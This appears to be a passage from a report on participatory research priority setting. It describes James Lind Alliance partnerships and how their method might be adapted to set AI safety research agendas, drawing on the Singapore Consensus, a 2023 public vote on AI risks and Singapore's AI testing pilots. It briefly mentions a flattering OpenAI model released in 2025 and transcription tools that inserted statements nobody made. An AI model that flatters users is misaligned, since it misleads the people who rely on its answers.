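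The check also gives technical staff some power over what patients can ask for. Madden and Morley (2016), in *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership*, describe the Alliance's method as bringing together "hard" ideals about evidence and "soft" participatory practices. A patient may care deeply about a question and still see it dropped because a review has already answered it. That seems right to me only if the review studied people like that patient.

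### The interim survey

A hundred questions are too many to discuss in a day, so the organisers ask a wider group to choose the ten that matter most to them. They count the votes of patients and carers separately from those of clinicians, so that neither group can outvote the other.

At this point the heart partnership departed from the standard procedure by running two surveys, one on children and pregnancy and one on adults. The steering group had expected parents to be the most eager to respond and worried that their concerns would crowd out those of adult patients. The surveys ran from March to May 2022, and 250 and 252 people completed them.

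The steering group took the clinicians' top 15 questions and the non-clinicians' top 15 from each survey, and added two more to the adult list. Each workshop received 26 questions. Unless there were ties, the two top 15s shared only four questions in the children's survey and six in the adult one. Clinicians and non-clinicians evidently wanted rather different research, at least before they had talked to each other.

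### How the workshop reaches agreement

Before the workshop, participants receive the shortlist in random order and rank it on their own. On the day, three advisers from the Alliance run the discussions, using an adapted version of the nominal group technique, a method in which everyone gives a view before the group ranks anything. The day has five stages:

1. Participants split into three groups of up to ten, each with a balance of patients, carers and clinicians. They take turns to say which questions they think are most and least important, usually about three of each.
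2. The facilitator lays out the questions on cards in rough piles: important, unimportant, and disputed or unmentioned. The group discusses them and moves the cards until every question has a place in the order.
3. The organisers add up the positions from the three groups to make one combined list, and everyone comments on it.
4. Participants form three new groups, each including at least one person from every earlier group. They revise the combined list, concentrating on the top half.
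5. The organisers combine the lists again, and the whole room agrees on the top ten. If discussion fails, they vote.

Taking turns stops confident speakers from dominating, and changing the groups lets arguments from one table reach the others. The backs of the cards can show how different people voted in the interim survey, which gives absent people some influence. In a Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis, children aged 10 to 13 had ranked the questions in separate focus groups, and one question returned to the top ten partly because they had put it first.

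The James Lind Alliance concedes that different people on a different day could produce a different list, so the difference between tenth and eleventh place probably means very little. *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, an interview study with patients, parents and professionals from a juvenile arthritis partnership, also concludes that details of the procedure affect how much influence people have.

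The heart partnership held its two workshops in Birmingham on consecutive days in June 2022. In total, 21 health professionals and 18 other people took part, and nearly all of the 18 were patients or parents. Another 11 people, six of them patients or parents, dropped out at short notice because of rail strikes, Covid or family illness. The organisers kept patients and parents out of groups that included their own clinicians.

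Participants in both workshops agreed quickly. Drury and colleagues take this as a sign of clear consensus, and it may be. But clinicians and families had chosen quite different questions a few weeks earlier, so some people must have changed their minds or given way, and it would be useful to know which.

The partnership ended with two top-ten lists, which share six questions. The adult list also includes pregnancy, heart failure, irregular heartbeats and transplantation, and the organisers think a single list would have left out most of these. Splitting the exercise also had a drawback, because the move from children's to adult services made neither list even though it was a significant concern for both families and clinicians.

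### Publication and the bill

The James Lind Alliance requires partnerships to publish the full ranked list, the original answers behind each question, the evidence check and the number of people who took part at each stage. Anyone can then see how a parent's complaint became a research priority. The top ten usually names broad areas, which researchers still have to turn into precise questions. The heart partnership published its results in November 2022. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* reports that few studies have examined what happens to such lists afterwards.

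A philanthropist paid for the exercise and had no influence on the final priorities. Drury and colleagues list these main costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two information specialists, the Alliance's adviser and an administrator | £42,000 |
| Two workshops | £8,500 |
| Travel | £5,500 |
| Payments to patients and other public contributors | £4,500 |
| Total of these items | £60,500 |

The total is at the low end of the £60,000 to £80,000 they give as the average. About 7% of it went to public contributors. The list has no entry for the time clinicians spent on the steering group.

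Rangan, Upadhaya and colleagues (2016) report in *Research priorities for shoulder surgery* that their earlier partnership spent much less, £25,000 over 18 months. They collected 652 questions from 371 people in a survey and reduced them to 404, then 143, 49, 25 and finally ten. They saved money by holding meetings at their own institution and processing the data themselves, and they call the figure an "absolute bare minimum". Much of the difference in spending probably reflects work that other employers paid for.

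### What would change for AI safety

The closest example to AI in the Alliance's guidebook is a partnership on digital technology for mental health, which collected 1,529 questions from 644 people. It shows that the procedure can cover a technology as well as a disease, but I infer from the medical cases that almost every step would be harder for AI.

Hospitals, banks and schools use AI for different purposes, and a ward nurse could hardly rank a bank's questions about fraud detection. Rangan and colleagues thought common shoulder problems were about as broad a topic as one partnership could handle. AI safety is much broader, so a sensible exercise would cover something like note-taking assistants in hospitals. Even then, the steering group would have to balance at least three groups: patients, staff and hospital managers. The Alliance's partnership on adult social work also had three groups,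 and it sent each group's top ten to the workshop.

The open survey would be harder to distribute. People with heart defects generally know they have one, attend specialist clinics and can join charities. No register exists of patients whose notes an AI system drafted, and many of them will not know that it did. Organisers could ask hospitals to tell patients and hand them the survey at the appointment, which resembles the one recruitment method that seemed to work for the heart partnership. But a hospital could then quietly avoid the patients most likely to complain. Using several hospitals would help, as would reaching staff through their unions.

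Sorting the answers would raise confidentiality problems. The most useful answers might describe real incidents, and publishing them could identify a patient, breach a contract with a supplier or reveal a security weakness. The Alliance's rule that everyone can see the original answers would need to change. One option is to publish only the candidate questions and have two or three independent people check them against the confidential answers. The drawback is that the public would have to trust those people because it couldn't check the answers itself.

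Language models could speed up the sorting. Silva and Oduro used them to classify tens of thousands of papers, so they could group a thousand survey answers. The steering group would still need to check the wording, because a model could invent details as easily as whoever wrote the mesothelioma question did.

The evidence check would need the most rethinking. A three-year-old review of a surgical technique may still be a good guide, but one of note-taking assistants probably describes products that hospitals have since replaced. If organisers ignored all old evidence, almost every question would count as unanswered, making the check useless, but if they accepted it all, they might discard questions that new models had reopened. They would have to ask whether each finding depends on a particular model. An error rate probably does, while a finding that tired doctors stop reading drafts may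 hold for years. The check should also include recent papers and developers' own test results, since systematic reviews take too long to appear, and someone should repeat it shortly before the workshop.

The interim survey could stay much the same, with a separate count for each group. At the workshop, organisers should seat nurses and their managers at different tables, for the same reason the heart partnership separated patients from their own clinicians. A nurse who thinks the hospital audits too few notes may not want to say so in front of the person who set the number.

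The published list should give the date of the last evidence check and name the products that participants used. Otherwise, a researcher who reads it two years later could spend a grant on a fault that a software update has already fixed.

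## Choosing participants, scope and decision rights

An organiser makes most of the decisions that limit the final list before sending out a survey. The heart partnership decided not to cover causes, and then had to exclude 129 questions that people sent in anyway. An AI exercise must also settle its scope, and it faces harder decisions about who takes part and how much they may decide.

### What the exercise covers

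The James Lind Alliance suggests that a steering group check a proposed scope by asking whether the group can identify the people concerned, explain the topic clearly, and expect questions that people could rank. AI safety as a whole does badly on all three criteria, while note-taking assistants in hospitals do well. Broad exercises may also give participants less power. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much decision-making power people can gain when they give input directly on a general-purpose model.

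Covering a single sector has drawbacks too. The same language model may underlie both the hospital's assistant and a bank's chatbot, and participants in a hospital exercise would treat its faults as hospital problems. The exercise would also leave out people who ask a chatbot about a rash at home. A funder with enough money could run exercises in several sectors and look for questions that recur.

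The organiser then decides whether to ask participants about present or future harms. Asking only about present harms leaves out severe harms that have not yet occurred. If the funder has set money aside for those, the organiser should say so in the invitation, or participants will assume their list covers the whole research agenda.

Deciding whether to cover future harms is separate from deciding whether to cover harms that arise in deployment. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on the institutions and societies that use it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and machine translation that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", which a UN scientific panel reported. A model can pass every laboratory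 safety test and still cause these harms. An exercise that covers future harms but only studies models before release would therefore miss future translation errors of this kind.

Finally, the organiser has to decide whether to include policy. The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research. This keeps the agenda manageable for computer scientists but would exclude much of what patients are likely to ask. Removing a false entry from a medical record is partly a software problem, but it also depends on who has the authority to change the record. Two more of Orembo's examples, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse and a welfare system with no appeal, are mostly not technical problems. An organiser who can fund only technical work should still record such questions and agree in advance who will receive them.

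Organisers usually choose the participants, scope and decision rights alone. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research projects that called their design of AI systems participatory. Only eight involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI as the solution. Research agendas are different from products, but in both cases it is quicker for organisers to settle the scope alone. To share the decision, they should start with a rough scope that the steering group can change. If they instead begin by appointing stakeholders such as patients and nurses to the group, they have to guess who is affected before they know exactly what the exercise covers.

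### Finding the people concerned

An organiser can identify the people concerned by following a single piece of work through the system. With the note-taking assistant, the organiser would ask who speaks in the recording, who checks the draft, who used to type it and who reads it later. Later readers include family doctors and perhaps insurers. The organiser should then ask who is likely to get worse results than most. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society, recommends seeking out atypical users instead of the average one. Here, these might be patients who have a speech impairment or who speak through an interpreter.

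A stakeholder map grows quickly. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that a public-sector project involved agencies, a state department, a court, judges, attorneys and IT contractors. Not all of them need to take part, but publishing the map lets outsiders see whom the organiser left out.

Seats can go to individuals or to organisations that represent them. A nurse knows what happens on one ward, but a union can ask members in fifty hospitals, and its representative has less to fear from a manager. However, a union or charity also has its own policies to defend, and its active members may differ from the other people it represents. The James Lind Alliance includes both individuals and organisations on the steering group, and a wider circle of partner organisations helps to reach people. A good check on whether an organisation can speak for affected people is whether they can join it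 and replace its leaders. A research institute that writes about nurses fails this check, even if its reports are good.

There are three common ways to fill the seats:

- **Random selection** is the fairest between individuals. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe processes in which a representative group, generally drawn by lottery, makes the decision. Small groups can still miss people. If 5% of patients use an interpreter, a lottery for 20 seats has about a 36% chance of choosing none of them, so the organiser should reserve seats.
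- **An open call** reaches whoever hears about it and has time. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports a survey with 156 responses, of which 64% came from men and only two from people over 65. It suggests that the professional and institutional networks used to distribute the survey may partly explain the gender gap.
- **Invitation** is quick but depends on whom the organiser already knows. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. One researcher admitted starting with "the people we could easily contact" and leaving out those the project most wanted to benefit.

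Young's *Participatory AI?* links random samples of the public to political philosophy, where the main concern is legitimacy. Community research instead relies on lasting relationships with the people most affected, which are hard to build for a product used across many countries. A hospital exercise can get some of the benefits of both. An outsider could randomly select patients from the consultations recorded by the AI assistant, and unions and patient charities could nominate people for the other seats. The hospital would send the invitations itself to keep its records confidential, but it could not leave out patients who might complain, because the outsider would choose the names.

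The lottery would also reach patients who did not know that the hospital used AI, because the letter would tell them. Reaching people who don't know matters more in other sectors. Partnership on AI gives the example of a customer who does not realise that the support agent refusing them service is an AI. If the company keeps no usable records or will not share them, the next best sources are people who deal with the consequences, such as debt advisers and complaints staff. Orembo makes a similar case for civil society groups, which often come across harms long before they appear in formal reporting systems. Advisers, complaints staff and civil society groups will still miss people who were refused a loan and never asked why.

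Delgado and colleagues found that projects also used human and algorithmic stand-ins for the people affected. They mention researchers who have begun to generate user research data with language models. Such a model might help test survey wording, but a simulated patient cannot reveal a failure that nobody has written down, and discovering those failures is a major reason to ask patients.

No selection method can include people who are not yet born. An organiser could appoint an advocate for them, but those people could not correct or dismiss the advocate, and two sincere advocates could have completely different priorities, such as research on human extinction and research on the loss of skilled work. It seems more honest to have the advocate argue openly from a published brief, without a vote, and to rely on a budget set aside for long-term risks to protect future people.

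### Who contributed to the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus names its contributors and their organisations, so it is possible to count who took part. The count below includes the steering committee, writers and secretariat, and follows these rules:

- Each person counts once, under the first organisation given.
- Developers are organisations that train AI models, including state-backed laboratories, plus the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.
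- Deployers are organisations such as hospitals, banks and schools that mainly use AI, and do not build, study or govern it.
- Groups representing affected people are bodies made up of those people, such as unions and patient associations.
- Public research institutes count with universities, while think tanks, advocacy groups and other non-profits count as civil society.
- The staff of the International AI Safety Report, which 29 governments back, count as government.

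| Kind of body | People |
|---|---|
| Civil society | 38 |
| Universities and research institutes | 28 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 21 |
| Developers | 19 |
| Other AI companies (testing, data and software) | 8 |
| Affiliation unclear | 6 |
| Deployers | 0 |
| Groups representing affected people | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Five of the 19 developers work at the Shanghai AI Lab, which could count as a research institute. Ant Group, which has one contributor, runs a payments business and is a deployer as well as a developer. But no reasonable reclassification would put more than a handful of people in the bottom two rows. Even if all six people with unclear affiliations worked for deployers, they would make up 5% of the total.

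The group is less broad than it looks, because nearly all of the 38 people from civil society work for organisations that specialise in AI. Seven of them work for the Future of Life Institute. Ten of the 21 government contributors work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which hosted the meeting.

The zeros reflect whom the organisers were looking for. IMDA says on its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), that it convened "the top global AI experts", a criterion that would exclude a ward nurse. That criterion is sensible for much of a technical agenda. It makes less sense for child safety and mental health, which the 2026 agenda also covers, since no children's charity or patient group appears among the identifiable affiliations. Some contributors may have consulted such groups beforehand, which a list of names would not show.

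### African and other under-represented participants

Participants in the Singapore meeting came from 13 countries, compared with 11 for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Participation in international AI safety work is also narrow more generally. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

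The most direct African response is to propose a separate agenda. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that global processes have not meaningfully included African perspectives. Only 26.8% of the states they looked at showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. One of the 25 authors, Stephanie Kasaon, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

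This agenda covers places and languages that other agendas neglect, but researchers and policy specialists wrote most of it too. The author list includes no hospital, bank or trade union, so African nurses and borrowers may still have had no part in choosing the questions.

A government ministry could represent its country without raising the harms that citizens experience from AI. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied speeches, press releases and national strategies, and concluded that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. Orembo argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence, and proposes a regional safety institute that works with civil society.

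There is some evidence that wider participation changes what people discuss. Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) credits it with helping to shift the agenda towards wider access to AI and development priorities, citing the India AI Impact Summit 2026 as an example. But this account comes from scholars who favour wider participation, and India's own priorities as host might explain much of the shift.

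### How much participants may decide

An organiser can call almost anything participation, so it should state which decision rights it is giving people. An outsider can check the claim against the records:

| Right | What participants can do | What an outsider should find |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read the agenda | An announcement made after the decision |
| Being consulted | Comment or suggest questions | A request for input, with the organiser free to ignore it |
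| A vote | Choose or rank questions | A counting rule published beforehand and a result that follows it |
| A veto | Stop a question or decision | A written power to refuse that the organiser cannot override |
| Part of the budget | Decide what some of the money pays for | A sum committed beforehand and grants that match their choices |

The quickest way to tell whether participants had decision rights is to find something they and the organiser disagreed on and see who got their way. If no disagreement was recorded, the next best evidence is a rule, published before the exercise, that says who would have. Without either, it is safest to assume that the organiser only consulted people. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, uses the looser criterion of whether there are decision points where people's input can shape the outcome. Looking for disagreement is stricter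 because an organiser can easily adopt suggestions it already liked.

By this test, the heart partnership only consulted the people who answered its first survey, since the steering group overruled the parents who asked about causes. The workshop participants voted on the order of the list, but none of them controlled research money. Anthropic's invitation to comment on its institute's agenda is consultation. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus commented on drafts, which also looks like consultation. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' exercise had a vote, because their rankings determined the priorities.

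Promises to participants can be hard to check. IAP2 (2022), an association for public participation practitioners, publishes a scale of participation with a promise for each level. Anyone can verify the promise at the top level, "We will implement what you decide". One level down, the organiser promises to incorporate advice "to the maximum extent possible", but only the organiser knows what was possible. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) similarly criticises AI governance frameworks for rarely including a concrete way to bind community input to changes in a system.

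Ovadya and colleagues offer a useful compromise for funders that cannot give up full control. Their scale runs from level 0, where an organisation decides alone, to level 5, where participants also control how and when decisions are made. At level 1, participants only inform the decision. At level 2, the organisation must carry out the participants' decision unless it amends or vetoes it through a process or criteria fixed in advance. At level 3, it has no veto unless the decision proves infeasible. A funder at level 2 could promise to pay for each of the participants' top five questions unless it is illegal or impossible to study, or already funded, and to publish its reason for each refusal.

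Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit an organisation to a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. They also note that an organisation can bind itself for a limited period, such as two years. A funder could try such an arrangement with a small part of its budget.

Different participants should also have different rights. Hospital managers can vote on questions whose answers they would use, but a general veto would let them block research into whether they audit too few notes. Patients have a stronger claim to a narrow veto, for example over studies that use recordings of their consultations. Giving patients and staff a share of the budget is the clearest way to show that their choices count. *The urban right to AI* (2026) explains that consultation alone may not be enough, because the organiser can keep control of the agenda, the data and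 the criteria for success.

### Conflicts of interest

The James Lind Alliance does not let companies that could profit from the results fund a partnership directly or set its priorities. Every steering group member declares their interests on a form. Businesses whose knowledge the group needs, such as high-street pharmacists, are a partial exception. They have sat on steering groups without taking part in setting priorities, and partnerships have to be open about the relationship.

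Gekker and colleagues relied on disclosure and review instead. They disclosed that three of them were from Irregular, including two co-founders with shares in the company, and that Everett Smith had co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Smith did the work while at RAND, but the paper's recommendations on agents could expand the start-up's market. The independent reviewers had to declare their own interests and received the full disclosure before they began. They checked the method for bias and assessed whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

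This is much better than saying nothing, but review cannot undo a choice made at the start. Irregular, which sells security testing, helped to design the workshop, and the experts there ranked specifications for security testing second for cost-effectiveness. They may well have been right, but readers cannot know what they would have chosen in a workshop that someone else had designed.

An AI exercise could treat developers as the Alliance treats pharmacists: they could explain how a product works and supply data, but not vote or pay for the exercise. It could not treat deployers such as hospitals this way, because it needs them to take part even though they have an interest in the results. The organiser can count hospital managers' votes separately and require them to declare any contracts with the supplier. Researchers who expect to apply for the resulting grants should declare that too.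 The Alliance's funding rule applies only to the cost of setting priorities, so OpenAI could still contribute to a research fund like the AI Security Institute's, but it could not pay for the workshop that chose the fund's questions.

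## Collecting research questions from people who are not researchers

Few nurses or patients think in research questions, and each way of asking them brings out something different.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open survey | A wide range of concerns in people's own words | The story behind a short answer | At the start, when nobody knows what will come up |
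| Wiki survey (people vote on pairs of statements and can add their own) | Broad concerns that a large group shares | People's reasons, and problems that few voters have met | With hundreds of participants and a general topic |
| Interviews | How a failure happened and why it mattered | How common it is | For sensitive topics, or to explain survey answers |
| Workshop | Disagreements and the reasons for them | People who cannot attend or do not speak up | Once there is a draft to argue about |
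| Incident reports | Specific failures with dates | Failures that nobody noticed or dared to report | Before writing a survey, and continuously afterwards |
| Joint testing with a deployer | Failures that testers can reproduce, and obstacles to measuring them | Harms that appear outside the test | When a question depends on access to a working system |

These methods work best in combination. A hospital exercise could start with incident reports, interview a dozen people about the puzzling ones, and survey everyone else.

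### Surveys, interviews and incident reports

An open survey like the James Lind Alliance's reaches many people cheaply. But if someone writes that the AI notes are "rubbish", the organiser usually cannot ask what was wrong with them.

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Americans diagnosed with depression in online sessions of about an hour, and gave each a $25 gift card. Participants used a chatbot that the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in up to four imagined situations, such as explaining depression to a friend or finding a new therapist, and talked about its answers as they went.

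The chatbot advised one woman to look for a therapist on her insurer's website. She had tried this before and knew that insurers list whoever is in their network, without knowing who is good. The chatbot's answer would probably pass a test for false statements, and in a survey she might have written only that it was unhelpful. Participants also wanted advice that fitted their lives, but some withheld the personal details it would require, and this conflict is almost a research question already.

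A study of 17 people cannot show how common a problem is. The participants came from a register of health volunteers and had all used chatbots before, so the study could not include people who refuse to use them. Interviews about illness also need care. When one participant became distressed, the interviewer paused the session to check that they were comfortable continuing.

Incident reports take little extra work to collect, because staff already write them for another purpose, usually soon after the event. They might show, for example, that a note-taking assistant began adding made-up medicines to patients' notes in March. But staff report only the errors they notice and think are worth filling in a form for. They may also record an AI error as the doctor's mistake, since the doctor signed the note. A ward with many reports may just have a manager who encourages them, so organisers should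 use the reports to find research questions, not to estimate how often problems occur.

### A public vote on AI risks in 2023

The best-known attempt to collect AI safety priorities from the public is *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on ways for the public to help govern new technology. In June 2023, CIP recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending a discussion with participants and responding to the findings.

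Over two weeks, participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The software showed them two possible endings at a time, and they chose the one they preferred or added their own. CIP wrote 92 endings to start the vote. Participants' additions brought the total to 136, after CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant or impossible to act on.

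Each statement's score is probably the percentage of its contests that it won. A statement that won 200 of its 300 contests would score 67, and an average one would score about 50. CIP describes the score as the ratio of wins to losses, but the published scores run from 20 to 67, and a ratio of 67 would mean 67 wins for every loss. A high score shows that people preferred a statement to the alternatives, but not how much they cared about it.

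Participants wrote all of the top five statements:

| Statement, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not over-rely on it | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for facts, hate speech, violence and harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |

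*AI Risk Prioritization*, by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the survey software, takes this as evidence that the public expanded the experts' agenda and did not merely approve it. That is partly right, since all 92 of CIP's statements did worse than the winners. But the winners are also very broad. Hardly anyone opposes AI that helps people, so a statement like that will usually beat a narrower one, even if the narrower one would make a better research project. Participants also added statements during the vote, and late additions had less time to collect votes, so their scores are less certain and more likely to be extreme. The wording of the two lowest-scoring statements suggests that participants wrote those too.

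CIP's first finding was that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The lowest score, 20, went to a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". However, the third-lowest, 35, went to a statement that AI is dangerous and needs regulation like nuclear weapons. Voters seem to have wanted something between these two positions.

One statement near the bottom, with a score of 37, reads "The language model does just repeat what the person using it will agree with." The word "not" is probably missing. If it was missing in the survey too, nobody can tell whether voters minded flattery. A clear answer would have been useful, because flattery became a serious problem for OpenAI two years later.

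Six participants then joined a discussion with OpenAI. CIP had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and checked that they were serious and available, so the six were not a representative sample. Some of them worried that relying on AI would weaken people's ability to think for themselves, and CIP recommended long-term studies of this. But CIP had sorted the statements in the main vote into 15 categories, and the one on thinking skills ranked twelfth by average score. The six participants may therefore have influenced this recommendation more than the thousand people who voted.

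CIP made six recommendations to AI companies:

1. Monitor the effects of AI systems after release.
2. Create evaluations for overreliance.
3. Show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use.
4. Share data on how people really use their systems.
5. Help the public to understand AI.
6. Create forums for public input, with real influence on decisions.

Only the second is mainly a research priority. CIP designed the exercise to find risks that researchers could build evaluations for, but participants cared more about who oversees AI. An organiser who wants research questions should also expect concerns like this and arrange for someone else to receive them.

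In its published response, OpenAI said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the discussion. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. Most of the response lists work that OpenAI was already doing, including grants to ten teams studying public input. The response includes no deadline or budget for any of the six recommendations. OpenAI kept its original promise, which was only to take part, consider the findings and respond.

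Its later record on overreliance is mixed, since its research on emotional reliance was still not part of its deployment process when it released the flattering model in 2025. CIP has continued to work on public input. Its executive director, Divya Siddarth, helped prepare a 2024 workshop that set a research agenda for AI safety.

### The Columbia Convening

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results of that workshop, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held it in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The workshop was about "open" AI, which includes models that anyone can download and modify.

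A working group spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper and designing five discussion topics. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* says that the group had twelve members, although its list of participants marks 16. More than 45 people then met for a day with a professional facilitator. The resulting agenda has one research area for each of the five topics, and does not rank them:

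- where public input could improve safety tools
- the future of filters for harmful content
- which safety tools developers of open systems have, and which they lack
- the risks of AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text
- what common definitions of harm and safety leave out

The background paper let fifty people produce an agenda in a day, which they could hardly have done without it. But it also meant that the working group had chosen the main headings before most participants arrived. An organiser could reduce this problem by letting participants replace one of the topics on the morning of the workshop.

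Mozilla lists 51 people, including some from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, universities, non-profits and governments. None of them represents a hospital, bank, school, trade union or patient group. François and colleagues deliberately included "AI system developers", meaning people who build applications on existing models. These developers have practical experience that a university researcher may lack, but they are more like the company that makes the note-taking assistant than the hospital that uses it.

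Problems in hospitals therefore reached the workshop second-hand. François and colleagues cite news reports of a transcription tool that inserted statements nobody had made, and a survey by an American nurses' union. They list such failures as topics for further exploration, outside the paper's main scope. A nurse at the workshop might have argued for including them in that scope.

François and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists of AI harms probably over-represent developers' views, and that safety debates focus on direct users and neglect other people whose lives a system affects. Their first research area is how to include those people, which leaves the task to a later exercise.

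### Testing products together with deployers

An organiser can also learn what needs research by watching deployers try to test their own products. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot did this in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore government agency IMDA, brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. (At least five of the 17 were really suppliers, whose business customers would be the deployers.)

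Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and its testing firm helped to measure some of them. This brought up local concerns that a general test would miss. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. The AI Verify Foundation reports that Fourtitude added royalty to these concerns in a later round of testing.

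The pilot is especially useful for setting a research agenda because the AI Verify Foundation recorded what got in the testers' way:

| Obstacle | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating suitable test data | 13 |
| Limited or slow technical access to the application | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security | 5 |
| Too little information about the steps inside the application | 4 |
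| Getting time from subject experts | 4 |
| Getting the same result when repeating a test | 3 |

Several of these problems could become research questions. For the first, for instance, researchers could ask how to create realistic test cases for rare illnesses without using patients' records. The figures probably also reflect the pilot's short timetable. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. With six months, the testers might have solved some of these problems themselves.

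One of the deployers was Changi General Hospital, which uses AI to summarise reports on colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and recommend when each patient should have the next one. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study (2025), the hospital and a technology company, SoftServe, tested the AI on about 100 anonymised reports. Experts had already recorded the correct facts, such as the number of polyps, and the correct recommendation for each report, and SoftServe compared the AI's answers with theirs. The exercise took around 30 hours.

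The testers learned that the AI sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, so testing the recommendation alone would have missed the error. They had no feasible way to create artificial reports during the pilot, and they did not run a planned check that the experts' answers were consistent. They concluded that 100 reports were too few to capture how much real reports vary.

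The test results are confidential to the hospital and SoftServe. This is frustrating for patients but acceptable for an organiser collecting research questions, because it is more useful to know what the testers could not measure than how well one product did. Deployers will probably also discuss obstacles more readily than failures.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation reports that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. In one, a medical school in Singapore tested a talking chatbot that plays a patient. The school spent about a week on the test and the testing firm spent 30 days. According to the foundation, they found that fixing one fault sometimes caused another. Other deployers could well have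 the same problem, so it is a promising candidate for research.

Google and three Singapore government agencies began a similar project on AI agents in August 2025. They spent about four months testing agents on three tasks, including helping people apply for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) separates measures that organisations can take now from issues that need longer study. Other organisers could make the same separation, since deployers often raise problems that have a known solution.

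Joint testing mainly reflects the priorities of the organisations that do it. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists what participants in the first pilot wanted afterwards: more training and shared experience, common standards, accreditation for testers, and easier access to testing. These requests are reasonable, and Singapore announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026. But they are what one would expect from companies that buy and sell tests, and a patient might instead have asked who tells people when a summary was wrong.

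### From a complaint to a research question

Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise colonoscopy reports, as Changi General Hospital does, and a nurse there makes this complaint. (The nurse and the complaint are invented.)

> The summary listed two polyps and the report listed three. I only noticed because the patient asked. We're meant to check every summary, but nobody has time.

The organiser first has to work out what failed. The software missed a polyp, which matters because the number of polyps helps determine when the patient should come back. The hospital's quality checks may have failed too. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard score for summaries may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count could make the whole summary useless. The hospital also relied on nurses to catch errors without giving them time to do so.

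A researcher might turn the complaint into this question:

> How accurately do language models extract facts from colonoscopy reports?

A laboratory could answer that with a few hundred reports, but the question leaves out the nurse. A better draft would be:

> How often do nurses on a busy ward notice important errors in AI summaries, and what would help them to notice more?

Someone then has to check whether research has already answered the question. Searching for the nurse's words would find little, because researchers call part of this problem "automation bias", a tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In 2023 CIP wrote that researchers had studied automation bias well in other settings but had not yet measured it for applications built on language models. That was three years ago, so the check must include newer work. If good studies cover AI summaries on busy wards,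 the organiser should drop the question and send the answer to the hospital. If they cover only older kinds of software, the question can stay.

The Changi General Hospital test does not answer it. SoftServe compared the AI's output with experts' answers, not with what busy staff would notice, and the hospital hoped eventually to do without manual checks. The case study does suggest showing the original text beside each fact, so that a reviewer can check it immediately. The organiser might therefore narrow the question:

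> Does showing the original text beside each fact help nurses to notice errors in AI summaries?

The new question is precise and easy to test, but it again leaves out the nurse's point that nobody had time to check the summaries. A study could find that the original text helps nurses who have ten minutes for each summary, and her ward would be no better off.

### How to check the wording with participants

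The organiser should take the draft back to the nurse, along with her original complaint. Asking "Is this all right?" is a poor test, because many people will politely agree. It is better to describe a possible result and ask what she would do with it. Told that nurses catch more errors when they can see the original text, she might reply that she would still have forty summaries to check before lunch. That reply would lead to a better question:

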